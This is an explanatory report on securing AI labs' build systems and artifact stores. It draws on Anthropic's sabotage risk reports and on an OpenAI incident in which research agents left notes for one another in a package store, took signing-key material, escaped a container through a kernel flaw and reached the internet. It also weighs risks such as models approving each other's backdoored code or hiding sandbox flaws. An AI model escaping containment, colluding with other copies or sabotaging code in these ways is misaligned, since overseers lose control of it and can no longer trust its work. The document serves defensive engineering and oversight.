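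The company also argues that monitoring doesn't need to catch most attempts. Most of this damage is reversible if someone finds it reasonably quickly, and one discovery would set off a search for similar cases. The arithmetic behind this is simple. If a monitor has a chance *p* of catching each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of catching at least one in *n* attempts is

*1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

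If the monitor has a 10% chance of catching each attempt, it has about an 88% chance of catching at least one of twenty.

Sabotage through a store may look more like the single attempt, because the altered file keeps having its effect without further action by the model. The attempts also may not be independent. If copies of a model all use the same method, a monitor that misses it once will probably miss it again. Each build that fetches the altered file is another chance to notice it, but only if the company checks what its builds fetch.

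### What changed between February and April

The grades for the two main kinds of reassurance moved as follows:

| Pathway | Model seems unlikely to try: February → April | Monitoring, review and related safeguards: February → April |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted sabotage of safety research | Moderate → moderate | Moderate → moderate |
| Code backdoors | Moderate → moderate | Moderate → moderate |
| Poisoned training data | Strong → moderate | Moderate → weak |
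| Self-exfiltration | Moderate → moderate | Moderate → weak |
| Rogue internal deployment | Moderate → weak | Weak → weak |

None of the grades improved, and by April Anthropic graded no reason on any pathway as strong. Its overall risk rating went from "very low but not negligible" to "very low, but higher than for previous models".

Yet Anthropic also called Mythos Preview the best-aligned model it had released. The two judgements are compatible because the model was much more capable and worked with less supervision. It sometimes ignored instructions to get past an obstacle, usually quite openly. Automated monitoring found it being dishonest about such actions, or trying to make them harder to notice, in fewer than one in 500,000 responses (0.0002%). That rate is very low, but it includes only what the monitoring detected, and a company that uses a model heavily can reach 500,000 responses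 quickly.

Anthropic also changed its definition of the threat. The February definition included innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations. The April definition excluded honest mistakes but covered harm that was an unintended side effect of misaligned behaviour, and it better fits what happened in OpenAI's package store.

Anthropic also dropped February's detailed list of findings that would undermine the argument, a less welcome change because specific limits are easier for outsiders to check and harder for a company to forget. Besides the backdoor test, the list had included a model working where fewer than 25 technical staff had any meaningful view of what it did, and a critical safety function in which models did nearly all the important work and no expert routinely reviewed it closely. In April, Anthropic said more generally that it was likely to repeat its analysis for new training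 runs that could change the result.

### Would anyone notice a plan spreading?

In an argument that applies almost directly to shared memory, Anthropic considered in the April report what would happen if a large piece of dangerous information spread to hundreds of copies of a model over a few days. It thought that, with safeguards like its own, an employee or researcher would probably come across the information. It also expected the first attempts to spread a plan to be clumsy, so the company would learn of the problem before it became serious.

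OpenAI's incident is a partial test of this, though its safeguards were different. Employees noticed the first message board, but the leaders handling the July incident didn't learn of it. The second board drew in 53 agents within three hours, far quicker than the few days in Anthropic's example.

Anthropic may well be right that a widely shared plan is hard to keep secret, at least for models that aren't trying very hard. But the argument also requires that whoever notices the plan recognises the danger and has the authority to stop the runs. For an artifact store, the lab therefore has to decide in advance who must act when a test run leaves something for another run to find.

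### The August report and its critics

Anthropic raised its overall rating again in August, from "very low" to "low". It cited recent cybersecurity incidents as a reason but maintained that its arguments probably still supported "very low", according to Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which quotes the company's report at length. Mowshowitz leaned towards "medium" but noted that none of these terms has a strict definition.

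The new report covered Mythos 5 and an unreleased "Model 2", which Anthropic was using "heavily" for coding, other agentic work and data generation, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). A model used this way helps produce both the company's software and its training data. The August list also restored two pathways about harm inside other AI developers and governments, which Anthropic had left out in April.

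The argument became more formal. Anthropic divided the risk by whether the company already knows about a kind of misalignment, and by whether it shows up widely or only in particular contexts. For each part it then considered three quantities:

*risk = probability that the misalignment exists × expected harm if it does × share of that harm left unmitigated*

Mowshowitz accepts the formula as true by definition but doubts that anyone can measure its terms. The formula still helps a little in deciding what to work on, since defences around an artifact store mostly reduce the last term.

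Anthropic's argument depends mostly on the claim that current models lack strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine oversight without leaving evidence. If that is true, finding no evidence of a hidden plan is a fairly good sign that there is none. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one were wrong. Mowshowitz thinks it is probably right for now but expects it to become less so.

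He is less willing to believe that the company would notice trouble. During one of Anthropic's evaluations, models had unintended internet access 141,006 times, and nobody noticed until events at OpenAI prompted a review of past runs. This is a serious objection to arguing from the absence of evidence, since in this case nobody had been looking in the right place.

Mowshowitz also objects to using the eight pathways as if they represented everything that could go wrong, because a company is likely to be better prepared for dangers it has already thought hard about than for a surprise. Anthropic says it would invest in further mitigation against code backdoors if this became necessary, and Mowshowitz asks what would make it necessary and what Anthropic would then do. Both criticisms seem fair. The pathways are still a good place to start, and a defender can prepare better for surprises by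 also asking what would happen if each asset changed for any reason.

### What outside reviewers can add

Anthropic began inviting outside review with its first sabotage risk report, on Claude Opus 4. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Bowman, Wagner and colleagues concluded that the risk was very low but not fully negligible. The company published the report with an internal review and a review by METR. It showed METR all the text it had removed from the public version, asked whether the removals were appropriate, and edited the report further after receiving the reviews (Anthropic, 2025).

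METR reviewed the Opus 4.6 report twice, first in a version dated February 11 and then in a revised version that Anthropic sent on March 3. METR (2026) expected the public report to be updated to match the revised version's content, and said it would publish a new review if any differences materially affected its opinions. Such records are valuable because they show readers which argument the reviewers were judging.

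METR used Anthropic's report, the model's system card, non-public material from Anthropic, outside research, and its own measurements of the length of software tasks the model could complete. Those measurements are an independent check on claims about what a model can do, but a reviewer like METR depends much more on what a company discloses when assessing claims about that company's build machines or package stores.

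A different worry comes from the external review of Google DeepMind's safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. If a model that is misaligned, or just careless, helps build the software a company will rely on to contain its more capable successors, its flaws could end up in that software.

Anthropic's reports give examples of this dependence. In February, people reviewed code before it entered the company's shared codebases, and Claude Opus 4.5 provided an additional automatic check. Mowshowitz infers from the August report that people no longer do most of the internal code review. Claude also checks whether training tasks might encourage a model to seek power. Opus 4.5 scored the tasks for the February report, but for the April report Anthropic used an early version of Mythos Preview, the model whose safety it was assessing. Employees looked at every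 task that scored above 5 out of 100 and found nothing concerning, but they would have missed any concerning task that was wrongly scored 5 or lower.

AI-built defences can still be useful, and companies may have little choice but to use them given how fast they now write code. But monitoring software should be listed as an asset and protected at least as well as the models it monitors. Its most important parts should also have a check that doesn't depend on the same family of models.

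### Assets, harms and defences

The table below combines Anthropic's pathways with what happened at OpenAI. A company using it would add the names of the people, agents and machine accounts that can write to each asset.

| Asset | Possible harm | Defence that answers it |
|---|---|---|
| Source code and CI configuration | A model inserts a backdoor that a later model can use | Least privilege for coding agents, and review by a person or a different family of models |
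| Build machines and their accounts | Other systems trust an altered program because it came from the official builder | Isolated builds, signed provenance and independent rebuilding |
| Packages and container images | One altered file reaches many builds, or runs leave notes for one another | Separate stores for test runs and production, and digest checks on every file fetched |
| Training data that has passed review | A successor model learns an unintended aim | No changes after review without a new review, and a digest check before training |
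| Model checkpoints | Weights leave the company, or somebody replaces them | Strict limits on reading, writing and outgoing traffic |
| Computing clusters and serving systems | A rogue copy of a model runs without safeguards | An approved list of running programs, compared regularly with actual use of the chips |
| Safety experiments and their tools | A false result makes a dangerous model look safe | Repetition of important results with separately built tools |
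| Monitoring software and logs | The company sees less of what its models do | Storage and administration that the monitored models cannot reach |
| Signing keys and login tokens | A foothold survives the repair of the original flaw | Short-lived credentials, and prompt replacement after any suspected exposure |

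## Limiting what models can write and share

A company can prevent much of what happened in OpenAI's package store by giving its runs fewer places to write and having them share less. Under least privilege, a run can fetch the packages its task needs from a store but cannot leave anything there for another run to find. Engineers can get close to this in several ways, most of which make researchers' work somewhat less convenient.

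### Whether a run needs the store at all

The simplest way to limit what a model can write and share is to run it without a package service. Engineers put everything the task needs into the container image beforehand, so the model has no store where it could leave notes, accounts or altered packages. This works especially well for tests, because the same task often runs many times with the same packages.

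Researchers have to build a new image whenever they want another package, and agents that are meant to choose their own tools no longer can. Test conditions may also become less like those in products. *What we learned today about this ChatGPT “container” environment* (Willison, 2026) found that ChatGPT's sandbox blocked general internet access but let package installers fetch files through internal servers, similar to the setup in OpenAI's research environment.

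Removing the store can backfire if a task needs a missing package, because the task becomes impossible and OpenAI's agents did much of their probing when they were stuck. The lab should check that each task can be solved with what is in the image. If a sandbox without a package service fetches a package, the control has failed. Repeated failed requests suggest either a broken task or an agent looking for a way out, and both are worth investigating.

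### Read-only and writable access

Most runs that need an artifact store only need to read from it. A run with read-only access can install packages but can't upload files, create accounts or change settings. Read-only access would have prevented OpenAI's first message board.

Some agents need to write files. A coding agent that repairs a library, for example, needs somewhere to put the result. The company can give it a staging area that other people's builds never use, and have the build system's account publish the package after review. This delays publication, but it prevents the agent from directly replacing a file that other builds already depend on.

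Failures should be easy to spot, because test runs with read-only access should create no entries. The first file OpenAI knows an agent left in its store appeared 22 days before the first deliberate note, so an alert on new entries could have warned the company that far ahead if somebody had followed it up. The alert would have to cover every kind of entry the store can hold, since agents did not build the second board from ordinary files.

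Even a cache that accepts no uploads can record information about its users, because its contents may depend on what earlier users requested. Engineers can largely avoid this by loading a fixed set of packages before the runs start, though researchers then have to use slightly older versions.

### A separate identity for each run

Each run should have its own login, limited to what that run may do. One run then can't act with another's permissions, and responders can cut off a single run without stopping the rest. Separate logins also make investigations much easier. With them, the store's own records could have linked each message on OpenAI's boards to a run. Wijk and colleagues had to do this from transcripts.

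Most of the extra work falls on the engineers who maintain the platform. They have to issue and withdraw tens of thousands of logins, and a fault in the service that does this could halt everyone's work. They should look for a login that appears in two sandboxes at once, or an action in the store that they can't connect to any run.

Removing a shared login does little if the store also accepts anonymous requests. OpenAI's July repair removed the shared login from new runs, but the company's timeline shows an agent afterward starting the second board with requests that required no login.

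### A separate storage space for each run

Runs with their own logins can still share a folder, so they need separate storage too. The number of pairs of runs that could exchange information through one writable space is

*n(n − 1) / 2*

where *n* is the number of runs. For 1,200 runs, about as many as there were agents on OpenAI's busiest board, the formula gives 1,200 × 1,199 / 2, or 719,400 pairs. These include pairs that never run at the same time. Separate spaces remove this route entirely, and smaller shared spaces reduce it a great deal:

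| How 1,200 runs share storage | Possible pairs | Other runs that one note could reach |
|---|---|---|
| One space for all | 719,400 | 1,199 |
| 12 spaces of 100 runs | 59,400 | 99 |
| 120 spaces of 10 runs | 5,400 | 9 |
| One space per run | 0 | 0 |

The arrangements in between are useful because researchers sometimes want agents to work together. A team of ten can share a space without exposing its files to the other 1,190 runs. The figures count pairs that could exchange something, though most never would. But one note is enough to start a message board, so the last column may be the better guide to the danger.

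OpenAI's *Sandbox security*, a guide for customers, recommends separate environments for users or workloads that must not share data. The main drawback is duplication. If each of the 1,200 runs kept its own copy of 5 gigabytes of packages, the copies would take up 6 terabytes. Engineers can avoid most of this duplication by letting every run read one fixed set of packages and write only to its private space.

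Engineers can check the separation by leaving a harmless marker file in one run and looking for it from another. OpenAI is adding automated probes that regularly test whether its controls still work, and this check would be a good addition. Separating storage inside the company doesn't prevent runs from sharing files through outside services. OpenAI's agents also kept files in an account on an outside hosting service, where other runs with internet access could fetch them.

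### Logins that expire

A short-lived login expires soon after its run ends, so a later model can do little with a copy left in a note. The year-long tokens that OpenAI's agents obtained would have been much less useful if the store had issued only tokens that expired by the end of the run.

Expiring logins are awkward for long training jobs. A job that lasts for weeks has to renew its login many times, and a failed renewal can stop an otherwise working job. Engineers can check whether expiry works by comparing the store's login records with the scheduler's list of finished runs and looking for any login still in use after its run has ended.

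Expiry gives little protection against an agent that has the signing key, because it can make new tokens. Engineers can reduce this risk by keeping the key in a separate service that signs tokens on request but never releases the key. An intruder that controls the store might still be able to request tokens, but it could not take the key or leave it for another model, as happened at OpenAI.

### Deleting what a run leaves behind

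Deleting each run's files when the run ends protects later runs from anything the other controls missed. At OpenAI, this would have removed the signing-key material from the cache before a different model found it.

Cleaning up after a run is much easier if each run has its own storage, because engineers can delete everything in it at once. A busy shared cache always has users, and engineers may not know which run created a file or who still needs it.

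If a run's files are deleted, researchers may lose partial results they wanted to inspect, and investigators may lose evidence. When OpenAI took its compromised store offline on July 5, it preserved the storage before rebuilding. A company could similarly copy every run's files to an archive that models cannot read, then delete the originals. Keeping everything for years would be expensive, so the archive also needs a time limit. If a run opens a file that predates the run and was not among its approved starting files, deletion has failed somewhere.

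### A network boundary around the store

OpenAI's sandboxes had no direct internet access in July, but the package store did, because it had to download packages. Agents got the store to send their requests too. As GitLab (2026) points out, companies usually approve destinations by asking what data could leave through each one. They also need to ask what an agent could reach if it took control of that destination.

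GitLab has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells software development tools, but OpenAI's account supports the argument. On July 9, an agent gained control of the virtual machine that its sandbox ran on and tried to reach the internet. OpenAI's network controls blocked the attempt, but the agent then got out through the package store.

The remedy is to give the store no internet access either. A separate import service that is unreachable from any run can download approved packages, check them and copy them into the store. The restriction has to be enforced outside the store, because an intruder who controls the store may be able to switch off any filter running on it.

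Researchers then wait longer for new packages, and engineers wait longer for urgent security fixes, so the import service needs a quick procedure for emergencies. Any successful connection from the store to the internet shows that the boundary has failed, but unsuccessful attempts can give an earlier warning. OpenAI's timeline records three unsuccessful attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt store on July 6, about 35 hours before the first successful one.

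### How OpenAI redesigned its research environment

After July 20, OpenAI began by shutting down nearly all of these routes. It denied all outgoing network access to runs in the affected environment and required them to use sandboxes based on small virtual machines. It also blocked their access to the package store, then removed the store from that environment. OpenAI restored a more limited way to run code fairly quickly and reviewed the remaining workloads one by one.

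A virtual machine provides a stronger barrier than a container because it has its own kernel, the core of an operating system. Containers on the same machine normally share one. Red Hat's *Layered sandboxing for AI agents* (2026) explains that an attack on a shared kernel could disable the security software that depends on it, including filters on an agent's network traffic. But a virtual machine doesn't restrict which websites its programs may contact, so *Why your AI agent needs two sandboxes* (Geiger, 2026) recommends using both kinds of protection. Red Hat sells one of the products involved, though the reasoning doesn't depend on which product a company buys.

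The agents first got online through a package service that OpenAI had deliberately let them use. The Stack, a technology news site, therefore argued from OpenAI's early disclosures that the sandbox design had not been the problem. OpenAI's later report suggests that the sandboxes mattered more than this. On July 19, agents used a publicly known kernel flaw to escape a container and take control of its host machine, then moved through the connected environment.

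OpenAI now has two layers of network controls for high-risk runs, one at the sandbox and another in the infrastructure around it. It has also added controls to stop runs and services from changing their own network limits. These measures are meant to keep an agent that breaks into a single run or service from reaching the internet. The two layers provide this protection only if they are independent. If the same administrator account can change both, an agent that obtains that account can remove both limits.

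Before the incident, some runs could browse the web through a cache that fetched live pages under central controls. In May, agents used it to reach the internet and write to an outside platform. OpenAI's August plan limited high-risk runs to a cached internet service but still let other research runs fetch live pages in approved cases. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training* that by October 23 the company had ended live internet access for all training of its most advanced models. These models now browse and search a stored copy of the web.

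OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* points out that research models may not have finished their safety training, which is a good reason to treat them more strictly than released ones. Still, a stored copy of the web goes out of date, and researchers can't easily use it to teach a model to deal with live services. A task that refers to a page nobody saved can also be impossible, like the kind of task that started the trouble in May.

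### The pause from September 20 to October 1

The ban on live access followed another escape. On September 20, a model in a training run got online through a misconfigured network service and reached a public chatbot, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until October 1. In a statement quoted in Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026), it promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". It also expected to need further pauses as AI develops.

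According to the public description, one mistake in a supporting service was enough to let the model out. OpenAI had said in August that its new controls would prevent a failure much like this one. But the company was still putting those controls in place, so the escape is better evidence that they are hard to apply everywhere than that their basic design is flawed.

OpenAI also had teams of its strongest models attack the new environment, using hundreds of billions of tokens. The agents found flaws in the sandboxes and in the separation between tasks, but OpenAI said they found no easy way to escape undetected by its monitors. The company sent fixes to several open-source projects.

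If a scheming model found a way out while testing its own containment, it would have a reason not to report it. Nothing in the public record suggests that this happened, but a company should still want people, and models from a different family, to repeat the most important tests. OpenAI expects future models to find flaws it does not yet know about. Constantin reports that complete isolation is also impossible for now because tests still need some outside connections to run and be monitored.

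OpenAI is not alone in accepting these restrictions. On October 9, Anthropic cut live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

### Is the delay worth it?

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes "great cost and delays" to the company's most advanced research. After the July incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its attempts, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It held back certain larger runs for longer. In mid-August, OpenAI still had a significant number of workloads to move to the new environment.

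The two pauses add up to about 25 days. They covered different work, so the total is only a rough measure of lost time. OpenAI also estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it monitors. Monitoring continues to use computing power after the pauses end.

Nobody can count the incidents that these measures have prevented. The best available comparison is OpenAI's quick repair in early July, after which agents were back on the internet in less than two days. OpenAI later had to stop much more work for much longer, so the quick repair saved very little time in the end. A delay of a few weeks seems reasonable for models that can discover new flaws in the software around them.

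Other companies may be able to make these changes more easily than OpenAI, which had to rebuild an environment that its researchers already depended on, a slow and expensive process. Read-only access, separate logins and private storage are fairly ordinary engineering, and a company can set them up before its runs come to rely on a shared store. It can reserve the more disruptive restrictions for its riskiest work, as OpenAI did in August when it applied its strictest rules to its Astra and cybersecurity models and to other cyber-related work. OpenAI also moved safety and alignment research to the new environment first, which makes sense when a pause would otherwise delay the research meant to make the models safer.

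The inconvenience will also lead people to ask for exceptions. A researcher with a deadline may need live access for one experiment, and an administrator may open a route and forget to close it. OpenAI warns that several seemingly unrelated changes, made over days or weeks, can combine to create a security gap. Every exception should therefore have a named owner and an expiry date, and engineers should test the boundary again after each change.

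## Checking where an artifact came from

Even if test runs cannot write to an artifact store, the build system's account still publishes packages there, and an intruder who takes over the store can change anything in it. A machine that fetches a file should therefore check it before running it, using information the store does not control.

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a public standard for checking where an artifact came from, now in version 1.2. It sets out what a builder should record about each artifact and what anyone using the artifact should check. It describes threats from outsiders and dishonest employees, so some of its protections work better than others against a misaligned model.

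### What a digest can prove

The consumer starts by computing the file's digest. The usual method, SHA-256, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number, usually written as 64 hexadecimal characters. Computing a digest requires no secret, and nobody has published a practical way to make a second file with the same SHA-256 digest.

Some older hash functions no longer offer that protection. An earlier version of SLSA's *Threats & mitigations* warns that, with SHA-1, somebody could prepare a harmless file and a harmful one with the same digest, get the harmless one approved and then submit the harmful one.

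Matching digests show that two files are identical, but not that either is safe. For the check to be useful, the consumer has to compare the file's digest with one that somebody recorded outside the store when the file was known to be good.

### The same image, requested by name and by digest

Suppose a company's deployment software needs the container image for a program that monitors its models. The team calls this image "monitor:4.2". The "4.2" is a tag, which OpenAI describes as a readable name that points to a particular image. At release, the image's digest begins with 7d1f. An engineer puts the full digest in the deployment settings, and a colleague approves the change. Later, an intruder places an altered image in the store under the same name, and its digest begins with c40a.

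| | Request by name | Request by digest |
|---|---|---|
| What the software asks for | monitor:4.2 | The image whose digest is 7d1f… |
| What the store sends | The altered image, c40a… | The altered image, c40a… |
| What the software compares it with | At most, a digest that the store also sent | 7d1f…, from the approved settings |
| Result | The altered image runs | The software rejects the image |

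The first request, by name, doesn't protect the company even if every component works correctly. The software may compute a digest to catch download errors, but it compares that digest with one from the same store, where the intruder can change both the artifact and its listed digest. OpenAI's agents relied on lookup by name when they put their own image in the cache.

With the second request, the intruder can withhold the right image and so stop the monitor from starting, but can't get the altered one to run. An image usually consists of many files, and the digest in the request covers a short list of the files' digests. The software checks that list and then each file on it, so one 64-character digest can protect many gigabytes.

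Fetching an image by its digest protects against substitution only if the digest comes from a trusted place. If the deployment software looks up the current digest of "monitor:4.2" in the store and then requests that digest, it will fetch the altered image. The same happens if someone copies the digest from the store's web page after the substitution. A reviewed file in the source repository is a good place to keep digests, provided that no account that can replace the image can also edit that file without another person's approval.

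An earlier version of SLSA recommends pinning the packages used in a build, which means identifying them by digest rather than by version number. The main drawback is that pinned packages don't update automatically, even to fix a security flaw. Many teams use a program that proposes new digests, but a reviewer can't tell whether a digest is good by looking at its 64 characters. The reviewer needs evidence of which source code and which builder produced the new file.

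### Signatures and provenance

A signer uses a private key to produce a digital signature over a file's digest, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed exactly this file, but not how the file was made. An intruder can easily create a new key and sign with that, so the consumer has to decide beforehand whose signatures to accept.

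Provenance records an artifact's history. Builders usually write it in a format from in-toto, an open project for securing the steps companies take to make software. The resulting record, called an attestation, is a signed statement about the artifact. DevGuard, a software security project, compares an attestation to a letter in an envelope. The envelope carries the signature, and the letter identifies the artifact and makes claims about it, such as which repository its source came from and which system built it.

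Under in-toto's *Statement layer specification*, a consumer matches a statement to an artifact purely by digest, so renaming a file does not separate it from its provenance. A statement may list digests from several hashing methods, and a match on any one is enough. A consumer that still accepts an old, weak method therefore gets only weak protection, even if the statement also includes a SHA-256 digest.

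An intruder could pass a digest check by replacing the monitoring program with another genuine program from the same company, along with that program's genuine provenance. The signature and digest would both be correct, so the consumer would notice the swap only by checking the provenance against what it expects for the package it requested.

### The full check

For an ordinary package inside an AI company, the consumer's check has five steps:

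1. Compute the digest of the file that arrived.
2. Compare it with the pinned digest, if there is one, and with the digest in the provenance.
3. Check the signature on the provenance with a public key obtained earlier from somewhere other than the store.
4. Confirm that the key belongs to a builder the company trusts for this kind of software.
5. Compare the source repository, the type of build and its settings with the values expected for this package.

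SLSA's *Build* guidance puts the signature check before the digest check, but the order doesn't matter if the file must pass every step. For step 4, the consumer keeps a short list of builders and how far it trusts each one. A builder may claim a higher level than the consumer trusts it to meet.

The settings in step 5 matter because a build from the right source can still produce the wrong program. For example, a compiler option can switch off part of the code. SLSA therefore recommends rejecting any setting the consumer doesn't recognise. This becomes unworkable if the provenance contains a long list of commands that changes with every build. It is easier to keep the commands in a file in the source repository. The provenance then needs to name only the repository, and code review covers the commands too.

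In an attack on Codecov, a company that makes software-testing tools, someone used leaked credentials to upload an altered file to the storage from which customers downloaded directly. According to SLSA, provenance would have shown that the file had not come from the expected builder and repository. Some projects already make this check fairly easy. For example, under Janssen Project's *slsa verification* instructions, users give a checking tool the downloaded file, its provenance, and the repository and release they expect.

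The expected values need protection too. A consumer can accept the first version of a package it sees and raise an alert when later provenance differs, but this works badly if somebody altered the first version. An AI company that builds its own software can do better by having the team responsible for each package record which repository and builder the package should come from. A model that could edit those records could make an altered package pass, so SLSA recommends requiring a second person to approve changes to them.

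A company can check a package's origin when the package enters the store, when a machine fetches it, or periodically afterwards. Checking at upload protects every user at once, but an intruder with administrator control of the store might bypass the check or replace the file later. OpenAI's agents had that control, so a company facing similar agents also needs to have each machine check the packages it fetches. A periodic check helps only if somebody acts on a failure, and by then the altered program may have been running for days.

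### The SLSA levels

The levels in SLSA's *Build* track describe how hard it is to tamper with a build or its provenance. Those in its *Source* track describe how well a company controls changes to its code. A program can reach the highest build level even if nobody reviewed its source. The last column below applies the levels to a misaligned model.

| Level | Main requirement | What could still go wrong |
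|---|---|---|
| Build L0 | None | A model publishes anything the store will accept |
| Build L1 | Provenance exists | A model writes false provenance, which needs no signature |
| Build L2 | A hosted build service produces and signs the provenance | A model interferes from inside a build job |
| Build L3 | The service isolates build jobs and keeps the signing key away from them | A model changes the source or takes over the build service |
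| Source L1 | The company keeps its code under version control | A model changes code or its history without approval |
| Source L2 | The repository preserves its history and records how each version arose | A model adds harmful code under its own login |
| Source L3 | The repository enforces the company's rules for changes | A model's harmful change satisfies those rules |
| Source L4 | Two trusted people agree to each change to protected code | Both people miss the harm |

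Build L2 is less useful when the suspect is a model. SLSA describes it as deterring people who face legal or financial risk, such as employees who could lose their jobs. A model may have reasons to avoid getting caught, but it has no job to lose and courts can't punish it, so a company shouldn't count on this kind of deterrence.

Build L3 is a better minimum for software that trains, serves or monitors models. *From 0 to SLSA Level 3*, a set of slides, suggests asking whether an attacker with full control of a build job could produce a trusted attestation. This question matters for AI companies because their build jobs routinely run code that agents have just written. If the signing key is inside the job, that code may be able to reach it.

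Builds at this level also must not influence one another, including through a shared build cache. SLSA recommends labelling each cached result with a digest of all its inputs. Either the build service alone should be able to write to the cache, or each entry should carry its own provenance. Otherwise an uncompromised build could use a file that an earlier, compromised build left in the cache.

SLSA says forgery at Build L3 requires a flaw "beyond the capabilities of most adversaries". That assurance is weaker for a company whose own agents have found several previously unknown flaws in a package store. Build L3 is still a large improvement on L2, but the company should test the build service with models at least as capable as those that use it.

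A level applies to one artifact, not to the packages inside it, so a Build L3 program can contain an L0 package. The consumer can check those packages too, and then the tools that built them. But compilers are built with other compilers, so at some point the company has to accept a tool without a complete history. It makes sense to trace monitoring software further back than a program that draws charts.

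### What a public log adds

A private signing key that a company uses for years is an attractive target. Sigstore, an open-source signing project, reduces the need for such a key with two public services, a certificate authority called Fulcio and a log called Rekor. *Verified Builds* describes how they work together. A CI job proves its identity with a login token, and Fulcio issues a short-lived certificate for that identity. The job signs the artifact, and Rekor keeps a record. An intruder has no long-lived signing key to copy from the build system, but an intruder that controls the CI job may still be able to get signatures in the job's name.

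The log accepts new entries but is designed never to change or remove old ones. NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing* explains that this stops anyone from making a signature and then hiding it. This works only if consumers reject artifacts whose signatures are missing from the log. An intruder who wants an altered package to run must then leave a public record of it.

Rekor uses a hash tree so that a consumer can confirm an entry is in the log from a handful of digests, without the slow step of downloading the whole log. The log computes a digest of each entry, joins the digests in pairs, and computes a digest of each pair. It repeats the pairing until one digest remains, called the root, and then signs the root.

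Take a log with eight entries. To prove that the third is there, the log supplies the digest of the fourth entry, the combined digest of the first two, and the combined digest of the last four. If *H* is the digest function and *h* stands for the digest of the numbered entries, the consumer computes

*h₃₋₄ = H(h₃, h₄)*

*h₁₋₄ = H(h₁₋₂, h₃₋₄)*

*root = H(h₁₋₄, h₅₋₈)*

and compares the result with the signed root. A false entry would give a different root unless somebody could find two inputs with the same digest. The proof for eight entries needs three supplied digests because 2³ = 8. For *n* entries, the number is about

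*log₂ n*

A log with a million entries needs about 20 digests, since 2²⁰ = 1,048,576. At 32 bytes each, they take up 640 bytes. Doubling the log adds one more digest, so a billion entries need about 30.

Rekor returns this proof when the builder uploads an entry. Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA*, which announced the current version of the log, advises users to keep the proof with the artifact and its signature. The consumer can then check the proof without contacting the log. Uploading takes a few seconds because the log handles entries in batches, but this is a minor delay for most builds.

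The proof shows only that an entry belongs to the tree with a particular root. A dishonest operator could show one tree to the consumer and another to the people looking for suspicious entries. Outside witnesses can make this harder by checking that each new root extends the last one before signing it. Sigstore had not yet added witnesses when it announced the new version, but planned to do so soon.

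The log also accepts dishonest signatures, so somebody at the company has to compare new entries with the builds the company actually ran. Sigstore provides a monitoring tool for this. Public entries could reveal what a company is building and when, so an AI lab may prefer a private log. An intruder who controls a private log might rewrite it, but the lab can make rewriting detectable by regularly sending the log's signed root to an outside party.

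### Reviewing code and build definitions

SLSA's build track assumes that an attacker can start builds and publish packages but can't write to the source repository. Coding agents routinely write to source repositories. If an agent adds harmful code and the company approves it, every later check of the program's origin will pass, because the program did come from the right place. The company therefore has to catch the harmful code in review, before the build.

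At Source L4, two trusted people must approve each change to protected code. They must approve the final version, so an author can't get approval and then edit the change. Approval in one repository doesn't carry over to another. SLSA gives the example of SushiSwap, a cryptocurrency exchange, where a contractor added code that redirected money to themselves. A second reviewer could have caught the change.

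An AI company should apply the same rule to its build definitions, CI settings, lists of pinned digests and expected provenance values. A small edit to any of these can change what reaches every machine. SLSA also advises against exempting file types that seem harmless, such as documentation. If a change includes a file people can't read, such as a compiled program, the review tool should show where that file came from.

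The speed of modern development makes this difficult. SLSA notes that if a team merges 60 changes an hour, the main version of the code stays unchanged for only about a minute at a time. It suggests batching approved changes, which gives people and automated reviewers longer to examine a stable version. In November, OpenAI (2026) described building a new source control system after demands on its main repository grew at "a staggering pace".

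### When the author and reviewer are copies of one model

SLSA defines a trusted person as a human, so a model's approval does not count towards the two approvals that Source L4 requires. If an agent submits a change under its own login, two people have to review it. If an engineer submits the agent's work instead, approval from one other person is enough. But the engineer may have barely looked at the code, in which case the company records two human reviews when only one person really reviewed it.

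A company can grant a trusted program a permanent exception. SLSA intends these exceptions for automated work in clearly defined situations, such as copying reviewed code between repositories. No single person should be able to change the program's identity or code. A general coding agent doesn't fit this description well, because its behaviour depends on its instructions and on whatever it reads during the task.

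How little a second copy's approval adds depends on how often the two miss the same flaws. The chance that two reviewers both miss a flaw is

*P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)*

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a reviewer misses a certain kind of flaw 30% of the time. Two independent reviewers with that miss rate would both miss it 9% of the time. If the second reviewer is a copy of the first and misses 90% of what the first missed, both miss it 27% of the time, so the second review adds very little. Using separate logins and separate runs does not make the two judgements independent.

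A deliberate flaw is worse, because an author that shares the reviewer's weights has a good idea of what the reviewer will notice. The reviewer might also recognise the flaw and approve it anyway. SLSA does not address two trusted people who cooperate on a bad change, and an old draft of its *Source integrity threats* calls the two-person rule a "proxy". But SLSA warns about one person controlling several accounts, which may be the closer comparison for copies of a model. Wijk and colleagues found that OpenAI's agents were willing to risk their own tests for the group, which is another reason for caution, although those agents were not reviewing code.

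On the other hand, one model can be good at spotting another's bad behaviour. OpenAI's coding agent Codex has a mode in which a second model reviews actions that need extra permissions before they run. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each tested run from the Hugging Face incident. But those agents were breaking into systems fairly openly, and a subtle flaw in a long code change would probably be much harder to catch.

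Model review still catches honest mistakes, so a company should keep using it but not count it as a second person's approval. If the company can't have two people review every change, it can reserve double human review for build definitions, verification rules and monitoring code, and have a model from a different family do an extra check on other changes. It can also plant harmless test flaws and measure how many of the first reviewer's misses the second reviewer catches. This is a much better measure of the second review's value than either reviewer's overall score.

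### Where a valid record can mislead

An artifact that passes every check may have been built from harmful source code that reviewers approved. SLSA does not currently address reviewers who are deceived or who approve changes without reading them. Provenance is still useful once somebody finds the harmful code, because it shows which artifacts were built from it, so the company can withdraw them.

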